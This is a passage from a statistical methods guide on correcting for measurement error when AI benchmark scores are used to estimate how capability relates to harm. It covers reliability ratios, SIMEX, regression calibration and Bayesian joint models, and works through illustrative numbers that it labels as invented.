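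Schimmack recommends that researchers publish every result and focus on confidence intervals instead of single estimates. In the twelve-model example, the interval around a barely significant slope of 0.5 would run from just above zero to about 1. Dividing by 0.34 would stretch the interval to about 3, which at least shows how imprecise the study's estimate of the effect is.

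## Correcting the slope with repeated measurements

An analyst can correct for regression dilution by dividing the fitted slope by the reliability ratio, but can't estimate that ratio from the twelve scores alone. Their variance is 131.25 on average, and it would be the same whether true capability contributed 100 and error 31.25, or the other way round. Every correction therefore needs a separate estimate of the error variance, which usually means measuring each model more than once.

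### Estimating the error variance

The obvious approach is to run the whole test several times on each model. If $W_{mk}$ is the score of model $m$ on run $k$, and $\bar W_m$ is that model's average over $K$ runs, then with $M$ models

$$\text{error variance of one run} = \frac{\sum_m \sum_k (W_{mk}-\bar W_m)^2}{M(K-1)}$$

If the regression uses each model's average score instead of a single run, the analyst has to divide this by $K$. In the constructed example, the formula would give about 25 instead of 31.25. Reruns can't reveal the missing 6.25, which comes from tasks that suit some models better than others.

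*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on a code benchmark. Depending on the model, stable differences between tasks accounted for 59–95% of the variance in individual results. When a model's score is used to estimate its general capability, that share of the error would remain even with unlimited reruns, although the part that is the same for all models doesn't affect a slope.

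Reruns on a single afternoon also miss changes from day to day. *GardenBench* (2026) is a set of tests that costs less than $50 to run, so evaluators can put the same prompts to a model every day. The way evaluators reach the model matters too. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the test–retest reliability of one GPT-5.3 model on MMLU was 99.1% through the programming interface and 90.9% through the chatbot. Reruns through the programming interface would therefore understate the noise in scores from the chatbot. (These percentages describe one model at a time, so they are not reliability ratios, which compare differences between models with noise.)

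An analyst with only one run per model can split the 40 tasks into two sets of 20 and score each set separately. Half the difference between a model's two scores varies across models by as much as the error in the full score, so its variance estimates the whole 31.25. A single split is very imprecise, though. With twelve models, a typical 95% interval would run from about 16 to 90. It is better to average over all possible splits, and there is a shortcut that gives the same answer. If $y_{mi}$ is the result of model $m$ on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks,

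$$\text{error variance} = \frac{1}{N}\times\frac{\sum_m\sum_i (y_{mi}-\bar y_m-\bar y_i+\bar y)^2}{(M-1)(N-1)}$$

The formula removes each model's average and each task's average, then measures what remains.

Researchers more often report the correlation $r$ between the two halves. Because each half is noisier than the full test, they convert $r$ to $\lambda$ with the Spearman–Brown formula, $\lambda = 2r/(1+r)$. In the example, $r$ is 0.62 and $\lambda$ is 0.76.

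Splitting the tasks does not detect errors that affect a whole run, such as those from a prompt format that a model handles badly, because both halves have the same format. Evaluators can include this kind of error by varying the wording between runs. Psychologists call consistency across different wordings parallel-forms reliability, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking it separately from consistency across identical runs.

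| Design | Error it includes | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks and prompt, several runs | Luck on a particular run | Tasks that suit some models, wording |
| One run, tasks split in half | Luck on each task, tasks that suit some models | Wording and anything else that affects a whole run |
| Same tasks, several prompts | Luck on a particular run, models' different responses to wording | Tasks that suit some models |

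An evaluator who varies tasks, prompts and runs together can estimate all these components at once. Bennett and colleagues point out that to find systematic error, researchers also need a second instrument that they can assume is free of it.

### Published reliabilities of AI benchmarks

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They repeatedly drew small random sets of items from six benchmarks and estimated how reliably each set measured differences between models. The table gives their median estimates when they treated each benchmark as a separate ability.

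| Benchmark | What it tests | Reliability of a small item set |
|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.84 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 0.69 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 0.62 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.32 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.29 |

For comparison, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives 0.70–0.90 as a common range of reliability for established psychological tests on people. An estimate of general ability from all six benchmarks combined had a reliability of 0.82–0.89.

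An analyst should not divide a slope by 0.29 because the scores came from GPQA. The full benchmark has 1,192 items on this leaderboard, and a longer test is more reliable. For a test $n$ times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula becomes

$$\lambda_n = \frac{n\lambda}{1+(n-1)\lambda}$$

so a test 60 times as long as one with a reliability of 0.29 would reach 0.96. That is close to the 0.97 that Wang, Han and colleagues found for GPQA-Diamond. But the formula assumes that errors on different items are unrelated. Hardy and colleagues found links between items that none of their models of ability could explain, and such links can make a test look more reliable than it is.

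The low figure for GPQA also reflects which models took the test. The leaderboard models averaged 30%, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of them probably differed mainly in luck. It is therefore safer to take an error variance from another study and combine it with the variance of one's own scores than to borrow a reliability ratio. Even the error variance may not carry over to new models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports split-half reliabilities above 0.92 for a personality questionnaire, but cautions that stable answers from the same 25 models do not show that its scales would hold for new ones.

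Hardy and colleagues also report "reliabilities" of 0.53 and 0.97 for scaling laws. These measure how consistently performance rises with model size in different settings. They do not measure noise in an individual score, so dividing a slope by them would be a mistake.

### Dividing by the reliability ratio

The simplest correction needs the fitted slope, the variance of the scores and the error variance. For the twelve models,

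$$\lambda = \frac{131.25-31.25}{131.25} \approx 0.76 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.38}{0.76} = 0.5$$

The result is 0.5, the true slope. In a real sample of twelve models, the fitted slope and the variance would both differ from these averages, so the corrected slope would equal 0.5 only by chance.

If the regression has other predictors, the analyst has to calculate λ using the variance that remains in the scores after accounting for them, as Nab and Groenwold explain. In the earlier regression that included release date, the remaining variance was 67.25, which gives a λ of 0.54. Dividing the score's slope of 0.27 by 0.54 again gives 0.5.

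The method becomes unreliable when the error variance is close to the variance of the scores, because λ is then close to zero and the corrected slope becomes very large. With twelve models whose capabilities vary as little as those of the frontier models, the variance of the scores would by chance be less than the error variance of 31.25 in more than one sample in five. The estimated variance of true capability would then be negative, which is impossible, so the method would give no usable answer.

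### Regression calibration

Regression calibration uses the same inputs but corrects the scores instead of the slope. The analyst replaces each score with the best estimate of true capability, $50 + 0.76\,(W-50)$, and then fits the harm model to these calibrated scores. Scores of 35% and 65%, for example, become 38.6% and 61.4%. The diluted line rises by 11.4 percentage points between those two scores. The raw scores are 30 points apart and the calibrated ones only 22.9, so the slope is now

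$$\frac{11.4}{22.9} \approx 0.5$$

For a straight line with one predictor, calibration gives the same result as dividing the slope by λ. Calibration is more useful when evaluators tested some models more thoroughly than others. A score of 65% from a single run becomes 61.4%. If the 65% is the average of five runs, λ is 0.90 and the calibrated score is 63.5%.

Calibration can also remove the false effect of release date, but only if the analyst pulls each score towards the typical capability for its date rather than the overall average of 50%. A regression on these calibrated scores and the date gives a slope of 0.5 for capability and zero for the date. If the analyst ignores the date when calibrating and adds it to the regression afterwards, the slope for capability is only 0.35 and the false effect remains.

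Standard software treats calibrated scores as exact, so its standard errors are too small. The usual remedy is the bootstrap. The analyst draws many random samples of models from the data, with replacement, and repeats every step on each sample, including the estimate of the error variance. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Even the bootstrap is rough with only twelve models. Variants of one base model should be resampled as a group because they are not independent evidence.

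### SIMEX

Unlike calibration, SIMEX does not require a formula for the best estimate of true capability. In *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, Keogh, Shaw and colleagues present it alongside regression calibration as one of the simpler methods.

In the usual version, the analyst adds random noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance. At each level, the analyst repeats this about 100 times and averages the slopes. For the example, the averages would be:

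| Added noise, as a multiple of the error variance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, all twelve models | 0.381 | 0.340 | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.258 |
| Slope, frontier models | 0.169 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.085 | 0.073 |

The analyst then draws a smooth curve through these points and extends it to −1, where the original error would be gone. A quadratic curve gives 0.48 for the twelve models, close to the true 0.5. For the frontier models it gives only 0.27, because the relationship between noise and slope bends more sharply near zero noise than a quadratic can.

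Nab and Groenwold found the same weakness in simulations, where SIMEX gave biased slopes whenever reliability was below 0.8. In their maternity clinic data, SIMEX raised the estimated effect of blood pressure from 1.18 to 1.67, compared with 2.04 for regression calibration. Larger samples did not help, and with 10,000 people the 95% intervals from SIMEX contained the true slope only 53% of the time.

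SIMEX works with almost any harm model, including curves and computer simulations. *Does Timing Matter?* recommends it for this reason but warns that it still depends on estimating the error variance well and assuming the right type of error. According to *Measurement errors in control risk regression*, analysts can use SIMEX for any error they can simulate. With task-level results, they could add realistic noise by dropping tasks, since a score from a random 20 of the 40 tasks has twice the error variance.

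### Split-sample correction

Many capability indices have no natural unit, so researchers standardize them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Noise increases the spread of the raw scores, and dividing by this larger standard deviation undoes part of the dilution. As a result, measurement error multiplies the slope by the square root of λ instead of by λ.

Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, propose a correction for this case that needs only the results on individual items:

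1. Split the items into two equal halves, and compute and standardize a score for each half.
2. Regress the outcome on each half's score separately.
3. Divide both slopes by the square root of the correlation between the halves, and average the two results.
4. Repeat for other splits and take the median.

In the constructed example, a standard deviation of true capability is 10 points, so the true slope is 5 percentage points of harm per standard deviation. A half-test gives a slope of 3.9. The correlation between the halves is 0.62, and its square root is 0.78. Dividing 3.9 by 0.78 recovers the true slope of 5.

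The two halves are unlikely to be equally noisy, but this has little effect on the average of their corrected slopes. If one slope is too high after correction, the other tends to be too low, and Jerzak and Jessee calculate that the average is nearly always within 1% of the correct slope for plausible amounts of noise. Errors that both halves share are a bigger problem, because they raise the correlation between the halves and make the correction too small. An evaluator could reduce these errors by using a different prompt and a separate run for each half.

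Jerzak and Jessee also show that two popular alternatives can be badly biased. One is instrumental variables, which here means predicting one half-test from the other and regressing the outcome on the prediction. This works with percentage scores, giving exactly 0.5 in the example. With standardized scores, it gives 6.4 instead of 5 because it corrects for dilution that standardizing has already removed.

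The other alternative is the method of composition. The analyst draws a plausible capability for each model from the range consistent with its score, runs the regression on the draws, repeats this many times and combines the results. This may look like a careful way to allow for uncertainty, but the draws ignore the outcome and so add noise to the predictor. In the example, a regression on calibrated scores gives the true slope of 0.5. Replacing each calibrated score with random draws around it brings the slope back down to 0.38. Random draws lowered Zhu's estimate of falling AI prices for the same reason. (A joint model of the scores and the outcome avoids the problem.)

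Different correction methods can give very different slopes on the same data. Using a survey of 3,059 Americans, Jerzak and Jessee predicted how strongly people considered voting a duty, on a seven-point scale, from their answers to four factual questions about politics. The slope was 0.42 uncorrected and 0.62 with their correction, while instrumental variables gave 1.27 and the method of composition gave 0.20. The true slope is unknown, but in simulations with a known slope, their correction came close to it and did about as well as a full joint model.

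Gilbert (2025), in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, shows that measurement error in a standardized outcome score shrinks the estimated effect of a treatment, and that dividing the estimate by the square root of the score's reliability removes this bias. Uplift studies that report results in standard deviations may need this correction too.

### The damage from a wrong error variance

Analysts can easily make the mistake of taking the error variance from a single model's error bar, which in the example would give 62.5 instead of 31.25. An analyst who knew that true capability had a variance of 100 would then add 62.5 to it and calculate a λ of 0.615 and a corrected slope of 0.62 instead of 0.5. More often the analyst knows only the variance of the scores, and subtracting 62.5 from that leads to a larger mistake.

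| Error variance the analyst assumes (all invented) | Corrected slope, all twelve models | Corrected slope, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 25 (reruns only) | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 31.25 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 62.5 (single-model error bar) | 0.73 | Impossible |

With a slope of 0.73, a 10-point gain in capability would appear to raise the expected harm from $10 million to $12.9 million a year, instead of $12 million. That error is about twice as large as the error from not correcting, and in the opposite direction. The corrected slope for the frontier models is far more sensitive to the assumed error variance. Assuming 40 instead of 31.25 more than doubles it, and an error variance of 62.5 would exceed the entire variance of their scores.

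### When correction makes the estimate less accurate

Dividing a slope by λ also divides its standard error by λ, so the correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for a link. With twelve models and exact harm data, a typical 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.54 becomes 0.29 to 0.71, which is correctly centered but wider.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the amount of other noise. The table gives each estimate's typical error, the square root of its average squared distance from 0.5. The figures are for an analyst who knows λ exactly, which favors the correction.

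| Twelve models (all invented) | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range of capability, exact harm data | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Wide range, harm data with a 5-point standard error | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Frontier range, exact harm data | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Frontier range, harm data with a 5-point standard error | 0.42 | 0.75 |

When the harm parameter comes from small uplift studies, correcting makes almost no difference for the wide range of models and nearly doubles the typical error for the frontier range. With λ known, the correction reduces the typical error only if

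$$\frac{\text{expected uncorrected slope}}{\text{its standard error}} > \sqrt{\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}}$$

When λ is 0.76, the slope has to be at least 2.7 standard errors from zero, more than statistical significance usually requires.

The same thing can happen in much larger samples. In simulations by Nab and Groenwold with 125 people and a reliability of 0.625, the average squared error was 0.015 without correction, 0.019 with SIMEX and 0.026 with regression calibration. But across the sample sizes they simulated, the uncorrected analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope only 45–91% of the time, compared with about 95% for regression calibration. Analysts may therefore get a better single estimate without correcting, but they should correct if they need reliable confidence intervals.

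### Choosing between correction and better data

An uncorrected line is still right for predicting harm from a similar model that takes the same test. Correction matters when the analyst wants the true slope, for instance to predict the effect of a large advance. It is worth doing when repeated measurements of the same models cover the main sources of noise and the slope is clearly different from zero.

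When there is only one score per model, or nobody has tested the effect of wording, it is better to report results for a range of error variances. Nab and Groenwold did this with their blood pressure data. They assumed that the error variance was most likely 48 and certainly between 37 and 59, drew many values from that range and corrected the slope with each one. The corrected slopes ran from 1.75 to 2.38, all well above the uncorrected 1.18. In the constructed example, error variances of 25 to 40 would give slopes of 0.47 to 0.55 for all twelve models, which is precise enough to be useful. For the frontier models, the slopes would run from 0.36 to 1.10, which would mainly show that the test is too noisy for them.

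More testing is then a better remedy than correction, if the harm data are good. With exact harm data and twelve models in the frontier range, averaging five runs of the 40 tasks would cut the typical error of the uncorrected slope from 0.34 to 0.22. Running 200 different tasks once would cut it to 0.16. Correcting the slope from the original test would cut it to 0.23.

When the harm data are noisy, improving the test alone barely reduces the error in the estimate. If the uplift studies have a standard error of 5 points, even a perfect capability test would leave a typical error of 0.42, the same as the uncorrected estimate from 40 tasks. Halving the studies' standard error, which takes about four times as many participants, would reduce the typical error only to 0.36 with the existing test. Also using 200 tasks would reduce it to 0.24. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore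 work out which source of noise contributes more to the error before paying for more runs.

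## Building the error into a Bayesian update

A line fitted to twelve models leaves a lot of uncertainty about the slope, so an analyst may want to combine it with what experts already believe. In a Bayesian update, the analyst writes the experts' view as a probability distribution for the slope, called the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible slope. The analyst multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 100%, which gives the updated distribution, called the posterior. An analyst who treats noisy scores as exact uses the wrong likelihood, which distorts the posterior.

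### Updating an expert's slope

Suppose experts on the attack step in the constructed example think that each point of true capability adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They are about 95% sure that the slope is between 0.2 and 1.0. The line fitted to the twelve scores has a slope of 0.38 and a standard error of 0.1. (With exact harm data the standard error was about 0.07. Here the harm data contain noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, roughly what 300 recorded attempts at the step per model would give.)

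When the prior and the likelihood are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average, and each weight is one divided by the squared standard error. An analyst who takes the scores as exact gets

$$\frac{0.6/0.2^2 + 0.38/0.1^2}{1/0.2^2 + 1/0.1^2} = \frac{15+38}{125} \approx 0.42 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{125}} \approx 0.09$$

But 0.38 is an estimate of λβ, the true slope multiplied by the reliability ratio. If the analyst knows that λ is 0.76, the correct likelihood puts the fitted slope around 0.76β with a standard error of 0.1. That is the same as having an estimate of 0.38/0.76 = 0.5 for β itself, with a standard error of 0.1/0.76 ≈ 0.13:

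$$\frac{15 + 0.5/0.13^2}{25 + 1/0.13^2} \approx \frac{44}{83} \approx 0.53 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{83}} \approx 0.11$$

| Treatment of the scores (all invented) | Data estimate of the slope | Weight on the data | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken as exact | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 80% | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Error allowed for | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 70% | 0.53 ± 0.11 |

The naive posterior is too low because it averages the experts' 0.6 with a diluted slope. It is also too confident because it treats noisy scores as exact, when they are weaker evidence. A change of 0.1 in the true slope moves the fitted slope by only 0.076, so the same scatter in the fitted slope leaves more doubt about the true one. The naive analyst would therefore give too much weight to a number that is too small, and put the chance that the slope is at least 0.6 at 2%, when the correct figure is 26%. The experts would also look less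 accurate than they are, because their 0.6 is much closer to 0.5 than to 0.38.

More models make the naive posterior worse, because the prior counts for less and the posterior settles on the diluted slope.

A few recorded incidents barely change the experts' view. With 20 recorded attempts per model instead of 300, the fitted slope would have a standard error of 0.29, and the correct posterior would be 0.58 ± 0.18.

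Among the frontier models, the expected slope is 0.17, and the same harm data would give it a standard error of about 0.14. The naive posterior is 0.31 ± 0.11, and the correct one is again 0.58 ± 0.18, close to the prior because the scores contain so little information. The prior also makes the estimate less sensitive to the assumed error variance. Dividing the slope by λ gave 0.36 with an assumed error variance of 25 and 1.10 with 40, whereas the posterior mean moves only from 0.53 to 0.62. This stability comes from the experts' prior, so if the experts are wrong, the frontier data will do little to correct the estimate.

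Epidemiologists have found the same pattern, in which the naive estimate is both low and overconfident. Rehms, Ellenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment*, studied lung cancer deaths among 34,809 German uranium miners. Each miner's recorded radon exposure combines estimates of the gas concentration, the type of work and the hours, and one estimate often covers many miners and several years. Treating the records as exact gave an effect of 0.118, with a 95% interval from 0.109 to 0.128. A Bayesian model of the errors gave 0.155, with an interval from 0.107 to 0.203, about five times as wide.

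The true effect of radon on these miners is unknown, so the study also simulated data with a known effect. The naive estimates were 27% too low for one effect size and 34% too low for another twice as large. The corrected estimates were within 4% of the true values.

### The joint model

Dividing by λ is enough for a straight line with normal errors. For item results, curved harm functions or models with missing scores, the analyst needs to write out the whole chain from capability to data. Bartlett and Keogh (2016), in *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error*, split this chain into a measurement model, a model of the true values and an outcome model. In the constructed example, these could be

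$$r_{mi} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{mi}), \qquad \text{logit}(p_{mi}) = \theta_m - d_i$$

$$X_m \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma_X^2)$$

$$k_m \sim \text{Binomial}(n_m, \pi_m), \qquad \pi_m = \alpha + \beta X_m$$

In the top line, which describes the test, $r_{mi}$ is 1 if model $m$ solves item $i$ and 0 if it fails, $d_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $\theta_m$ is true capability $X_m$ converted to the log-odds scale. The difficulties account for the error that all models share. The equation assumes that, apart from luck, only general capability and difficulty affect the result. In practice, models also differ in which tasks are hard for them and in how wording affects their results, so an analyst would usually add terms for both.

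If an AI judge grades the answers, the update should account for the judge's errors too. The AI Security Institute proposes Bayesian models that estimate a system's performance and the quality of the automated grader together. In its post on the method, the institute notes that graders can favor long answers and answers from models in their own family.

The middle line describes how true capability varies across models. It treats the twelve models as independent draws from one population, although several may be variants of the same base model, and it shouldn't be applied to a new generation. It uses a normal distribution for convenience. When Rehms and colleagues deliberately gave their model the wrong distributions for the true exposures, the estimates hardly changed. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) explains that the analyst can leave this line out with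 Berkson error, because the error model already gives the distribution of the true value around the assigned one.

The bottom line of the model covers harm. Out of $n_m$ recorded attempts with model $m$, $k_m$ succeed, and the chance of success rises linearly with capability. For an uplift trial, $n_m$ would be the number of participants using the model. This line of the model assumes that the score is connected with harm only through true capability, and that capability doesn't affect which attempts get recorded. The second assumption is doubtful for incident reports. If attackers with better models are harder to detect, the records will miss more of their successes and the estimated slope will be too low. Often only successful attacks come to light, so the analyst can count successes but not attempts. A Poisson distribution suits such counts, but the expected count is the product of the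 number of attempts, the chance of success and the share of successes that are reported, and the counts alone can't separate the three.

### Averaging over the unknown capabilities

The analyst never observes $X_m$. For a given slope, and given values of the other parameters, the likelihood for one model therefore adds up the probability of its data over every capability it might have:

$$L_m(\beta) = \int P(\text{item results} \mid x)\; p(x)\; P(k_m \mid x)\, dx$$

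As a simplified example, suppose a model's test results leave a 10% chance that its true capability is 50%, a 70% chance that it is 60% and a 20% chance that it is 70%. Attackers then use the model in 20 recorded attempts, 9 of which succeed. With a slope of 0.5, the calculation is as follows.

| True capability (all invented) | Chance given the test | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Probability of 9 successes in 20 | Chance given the test and the incidents |
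|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 2.7% | 4% |
| 60% | 70% | 30% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 70% | 20% | 35% | 11.6% | 32% |

Averaging the fourth column, weighted by the second, gives a probability of 7.2% for the incidents if the slope is 0.5. The same calculation gives 5.1% if the slope is 0.3. The incidents are 1.4 times as likely with the steeper slope, which is weak evidence for it. The analyst repeats the calculation for every slope, multiplies the results across AI models, and then multiplies by the prior. The integrals in realistic statistical models have no exact solution, so software draws random samples from the posterior instead, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

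If all the distributions are normal, the integral has an exact solution. Given the score, harm is normal with mean $\alpha+\beta c$ and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\beta^2\tau^2$, where $c$ is the calibrated score and $\tau^2$ is the variance of true capability that remains after observing the score. This is regression calibration with an explicit term, $\beta^2\tau^2$, for the extra variance from measurement error.

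Regression calibration and the Bayesian method should therefore agree when effects are modest, and in Bartlett and Keogh's simulations they mostly did. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 people, a tenth of whom had a second measurement. For a yes-or-no outcome with a very strong true effect of 2 and a reliability of 0.5, the estimates averaged 1.64 with regression calibration and 1.94 with the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method did worse than regression calibration when the measurements were poor and the outcome was noisy. With a true slope of 1, a reliability of 0.5 and predictors that explained a tenth of the variance in the outcome, the Bayesian estimates averaged 1.17 and the regression calibration estimates 1.04. Bartlett and Keogh used deliberately vague priors and note that more informative ones could reduce this bias. Twelve AI models tested once each are a much smaller sample, so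 the priors would matter more.

A joint model can also handle missing data, which are common in AI benchmark results. Bartlett and Keogh used a survey of 6,519 older Americans that had smoking status for only about half of them and lacked some blood pressure readings. The standard analysis could use only 2,667 people. The Bayesian model used everyone, because it treats each missing value as another unknown to average over.

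### What the data cannot separate

So far the analyst has known λ. With one percentage score per model and normal distributions, the analyst can't estimate it from the data. The data provide five useful quantities: the mean and variance of the scores, the mean and variance of the harm parameter, and the covariance between the two. The model has six unknowns: the mean and variance of true capability, the error variance, the intercept, the slope, and the scatter of harm around the line. Very different combinations of these six values therefore fit the data equally well.

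| Assumed error variance (all invented) | Variance of true capability | Slope | Variance of harm around the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131.25 | 0.38 | 11.95 |
| 31.25 | 100 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| 50 | 81.25 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

All three rows imply a variance of 131.25 for the scores, a variance of 31 for harm and a covariance of 50, so adding more models, however many, would not help an analyst choose between them. Because no variance can be negative, the data do limit the slope to between 0.38, where the scores would be exact, and 0.62, where capability would determine harm completely. Within those limits, the posterior depends entirely on the priors. An analyst who enters the experts' 0.6 ± 0.2 and a vague prior for the error variance would get a posterior mean of about 0.5, near the middle of the range. That happens to be the true slope here, but the match comes from the priors rather than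 the data, and the software would not warn the analyst of this.

Repeated measurements solve the problem by adding a sixth quantity, the variation between scores of the same model. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) lists such reliability data among the requirements for this kind of statistical model, along with validation data, which compare the measurement with the truth. Not everyone needs a second measurement, and in the American survey only 401 people, about 6%, had one. An evaluator with hundreds of models could rerun the test on a small random sample of them, but with twelve models it would be safer to rerun it on all of them.

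An analyst who has the item results can instead estimate the 31.25 from them without new runs, as in the split-half method. Estimating errors that affect a whole run still requires runs with different prompts or a prior based on other studies.

A prior on the error can greatly change both an estimate and its uncertainty. Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, reanalyzed a 1970s study in which coffee drinkers appeared to have a higher risk of pancreatic cancer. On the log-odds scale, the association was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.52. They then allowed for some people having misreported whether they drank coffee, using a prior that put the accuracy of the answers at about 90%. The estimate rose to 1.79, and the interval widened to between 0.67 and 4.44.

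The corrected interval is wider partly because imperfect answers are less informative and partly because the error rates are not known exactly. The lower end of the interval hardly moved, so the correction added little to the evidence that a link existed. Later research largely refuted the link. A correction for measurement error assumes that the rest of the study is sound, and if it isn't, the correction can enlarge a false result.

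The coffee data did contain some information about how often coffee drinkers denied drinking it. Nearly everyone in the study said they drank coffee, which would be very unlikely if denial were common, so high rates of denial were much less plausible under the posterior than under the prior. The data contained almost no information about how often non-drinkers claimed to drink coffee. Analysts can check how informative the data are by comparing the prior and posterior for each error parameter. If the two are nearly the same, the answer depends on the prior, and it is worth repeating the analysis with other priors. *Does adjustment for measurement error induce positive bias* (2009) did this with four priors for the precision of the measurements.

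### When harm data change the capability estimates

In the three-capability example, the incidents also raised the probability that the AI model's capability was 70%, from 20% to 32%. Statisticians call this effect on the capability estimate feedback. If the harm model is right, feedback is useful because an attacker's success is evidence about the AI model. It helps most when harm follows capability closely. In Bartlett and Keogh's simulations with a reliability of 0.5 and predictors that explained 90% of the variance in the outcome, the Bayesian estimates varied less than half as much as those from regression calibration.

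If the harm model is wrong, feedback carries its error into the capability estimate. Suppose that 90 of 200 attempts succeed because many of the victims share an unpatched software flaw. The joint model has no term for the flaw, so it would put a 99% probability on the AI model's capability being 70%, although the test made 60% much more likely. A company that used this estimate to decide whether the AI model had crossed a capability threshold would be basing its decision on the flaw in the victims' software. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) describes the general problem, in which an error in one part of a joint model harms the estimates from correctly specified parts.

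Analysts can respond by cutting the feedback, which means estimating capability from the test results alone, then carrying the uncertainty into the harm model without using the harm data to revise the capability estimate. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) reviews such methods. Pharmacologists often cut the link between a model of how a drug moves through the body and a model of its effects because they trust the first model more, according to *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (2021). In air pollution research, *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (2021) suggests a cut to keep a doubtful model of health outcomes from distorting the exposure estimates. Semi-modular methods allow only part of the feedback.

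For the slope, however, a full cut brings back the dilution that the joint model was meant to correct. Updating the slope on capabilities drawn from the test results alone is the method of composition with an expert prior added, so the slope is again 0.38 before the prior is applied. With the experts' prior, the posterior mean would be about 0.45 instead of 0.53.

The choice should therefore depend on what the analyst wants to estimate. A capability estimate for a safety threshold should come from the test alone, unless the analyst has good reason to trust the harm model. To estimate the slope, the analyst can let the harm data inform the capability estimates, or use calibrated scores, which also ignore the harm data but don't bias a linear slope toward zero. The analyst can also make a more limited cut by estimating only the error variance from repeated tests and holding it fixed. A badly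 specified harm model then can't distort the error variance, and the analyst can still average over each AI model's capability in the joint likelihood.

### Tools that supply parts of the model

For the measurement part, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a software package from AISI that can analyse evaluations, even those with 20 data points or fewer. It fits hierarchical models, which estimate each test's score partly from the results of related tests. These models pull a surprisingly low score on a small test towards the average of similar tests, and they pull it further when there is less data behind it.

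In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all questions would be 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance as midway between the two subjects' scores, with a wide interval. Whether that estimate is better depends on what the analyst wants to measure, and neither number would suit an analyst interested in attacks that consist mostly of coding.

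Another demonstration used 11,650 results from four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. A model's attempts at the same task usually all passed or all failed. A beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success vary from task to task, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model, in which similar tasks have similar chances of success. This affects the error variance in a harm estimate, because repeating a task that a model always passes or always fails adds little information about its general capability.

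The package's recommended rule for judging two models equivalent is risky for small evaluations. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With very few results, an interval can be wide enough to contain almost any other model's interval, so two models can count as equivalent only because there is too little data to tell them apart.

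The mixed models that Keller and colleagues fitted to 22 language models serve a similar purpose without requiring priors. They estimate each language model's underlying capability and each question's difficulty, and divide the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which the language models averaged about 83%. One task has questions about simple tables, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the language models answered the same question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Rerunning the test would therefore reduce the error more for the logic task, and an attacker who could retry would also gain more there. The mixed models' extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data.

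For the distribution of true capability across models, an analyst could use the size of each model as extra information. The structured capabilities model of Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, does this by adding measurement error to a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size. In simplified form,

$$B' = L\,[\,w \log n\,] + E$$

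where $B'$ contains the benchmark scores on a log-odds scale, adjusted for guessing, and $n$ is the number of parameters in each AI model. The weights $w$ turn size into several capabilities, $L$ gives the importance of each capability for each test, and $E$ is error. Earlier scaling laws of this type had no error term, so quirks of particular benchmarks ended up in the capability estimates.

Kearns fitted the measurement-error model to the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. To test it, Kearns left out one set at a time and predicted the best AI models' scores on that set. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the version without measurement error and 3.561 for predictions based on AI model size alone. The measurement-error model was better on 12 of the 19 sets, but its improvement over the version without measurement error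 was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that improvement came from a single set.

Kearns also argues that including model size removes a misleading "general ability" factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary factor analysis. However, the factor also broke up when Kearns changed the scale of the scores without including size, so the change of scale seems to be mostly responsible. The approach would be harder to use for frontier models, because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

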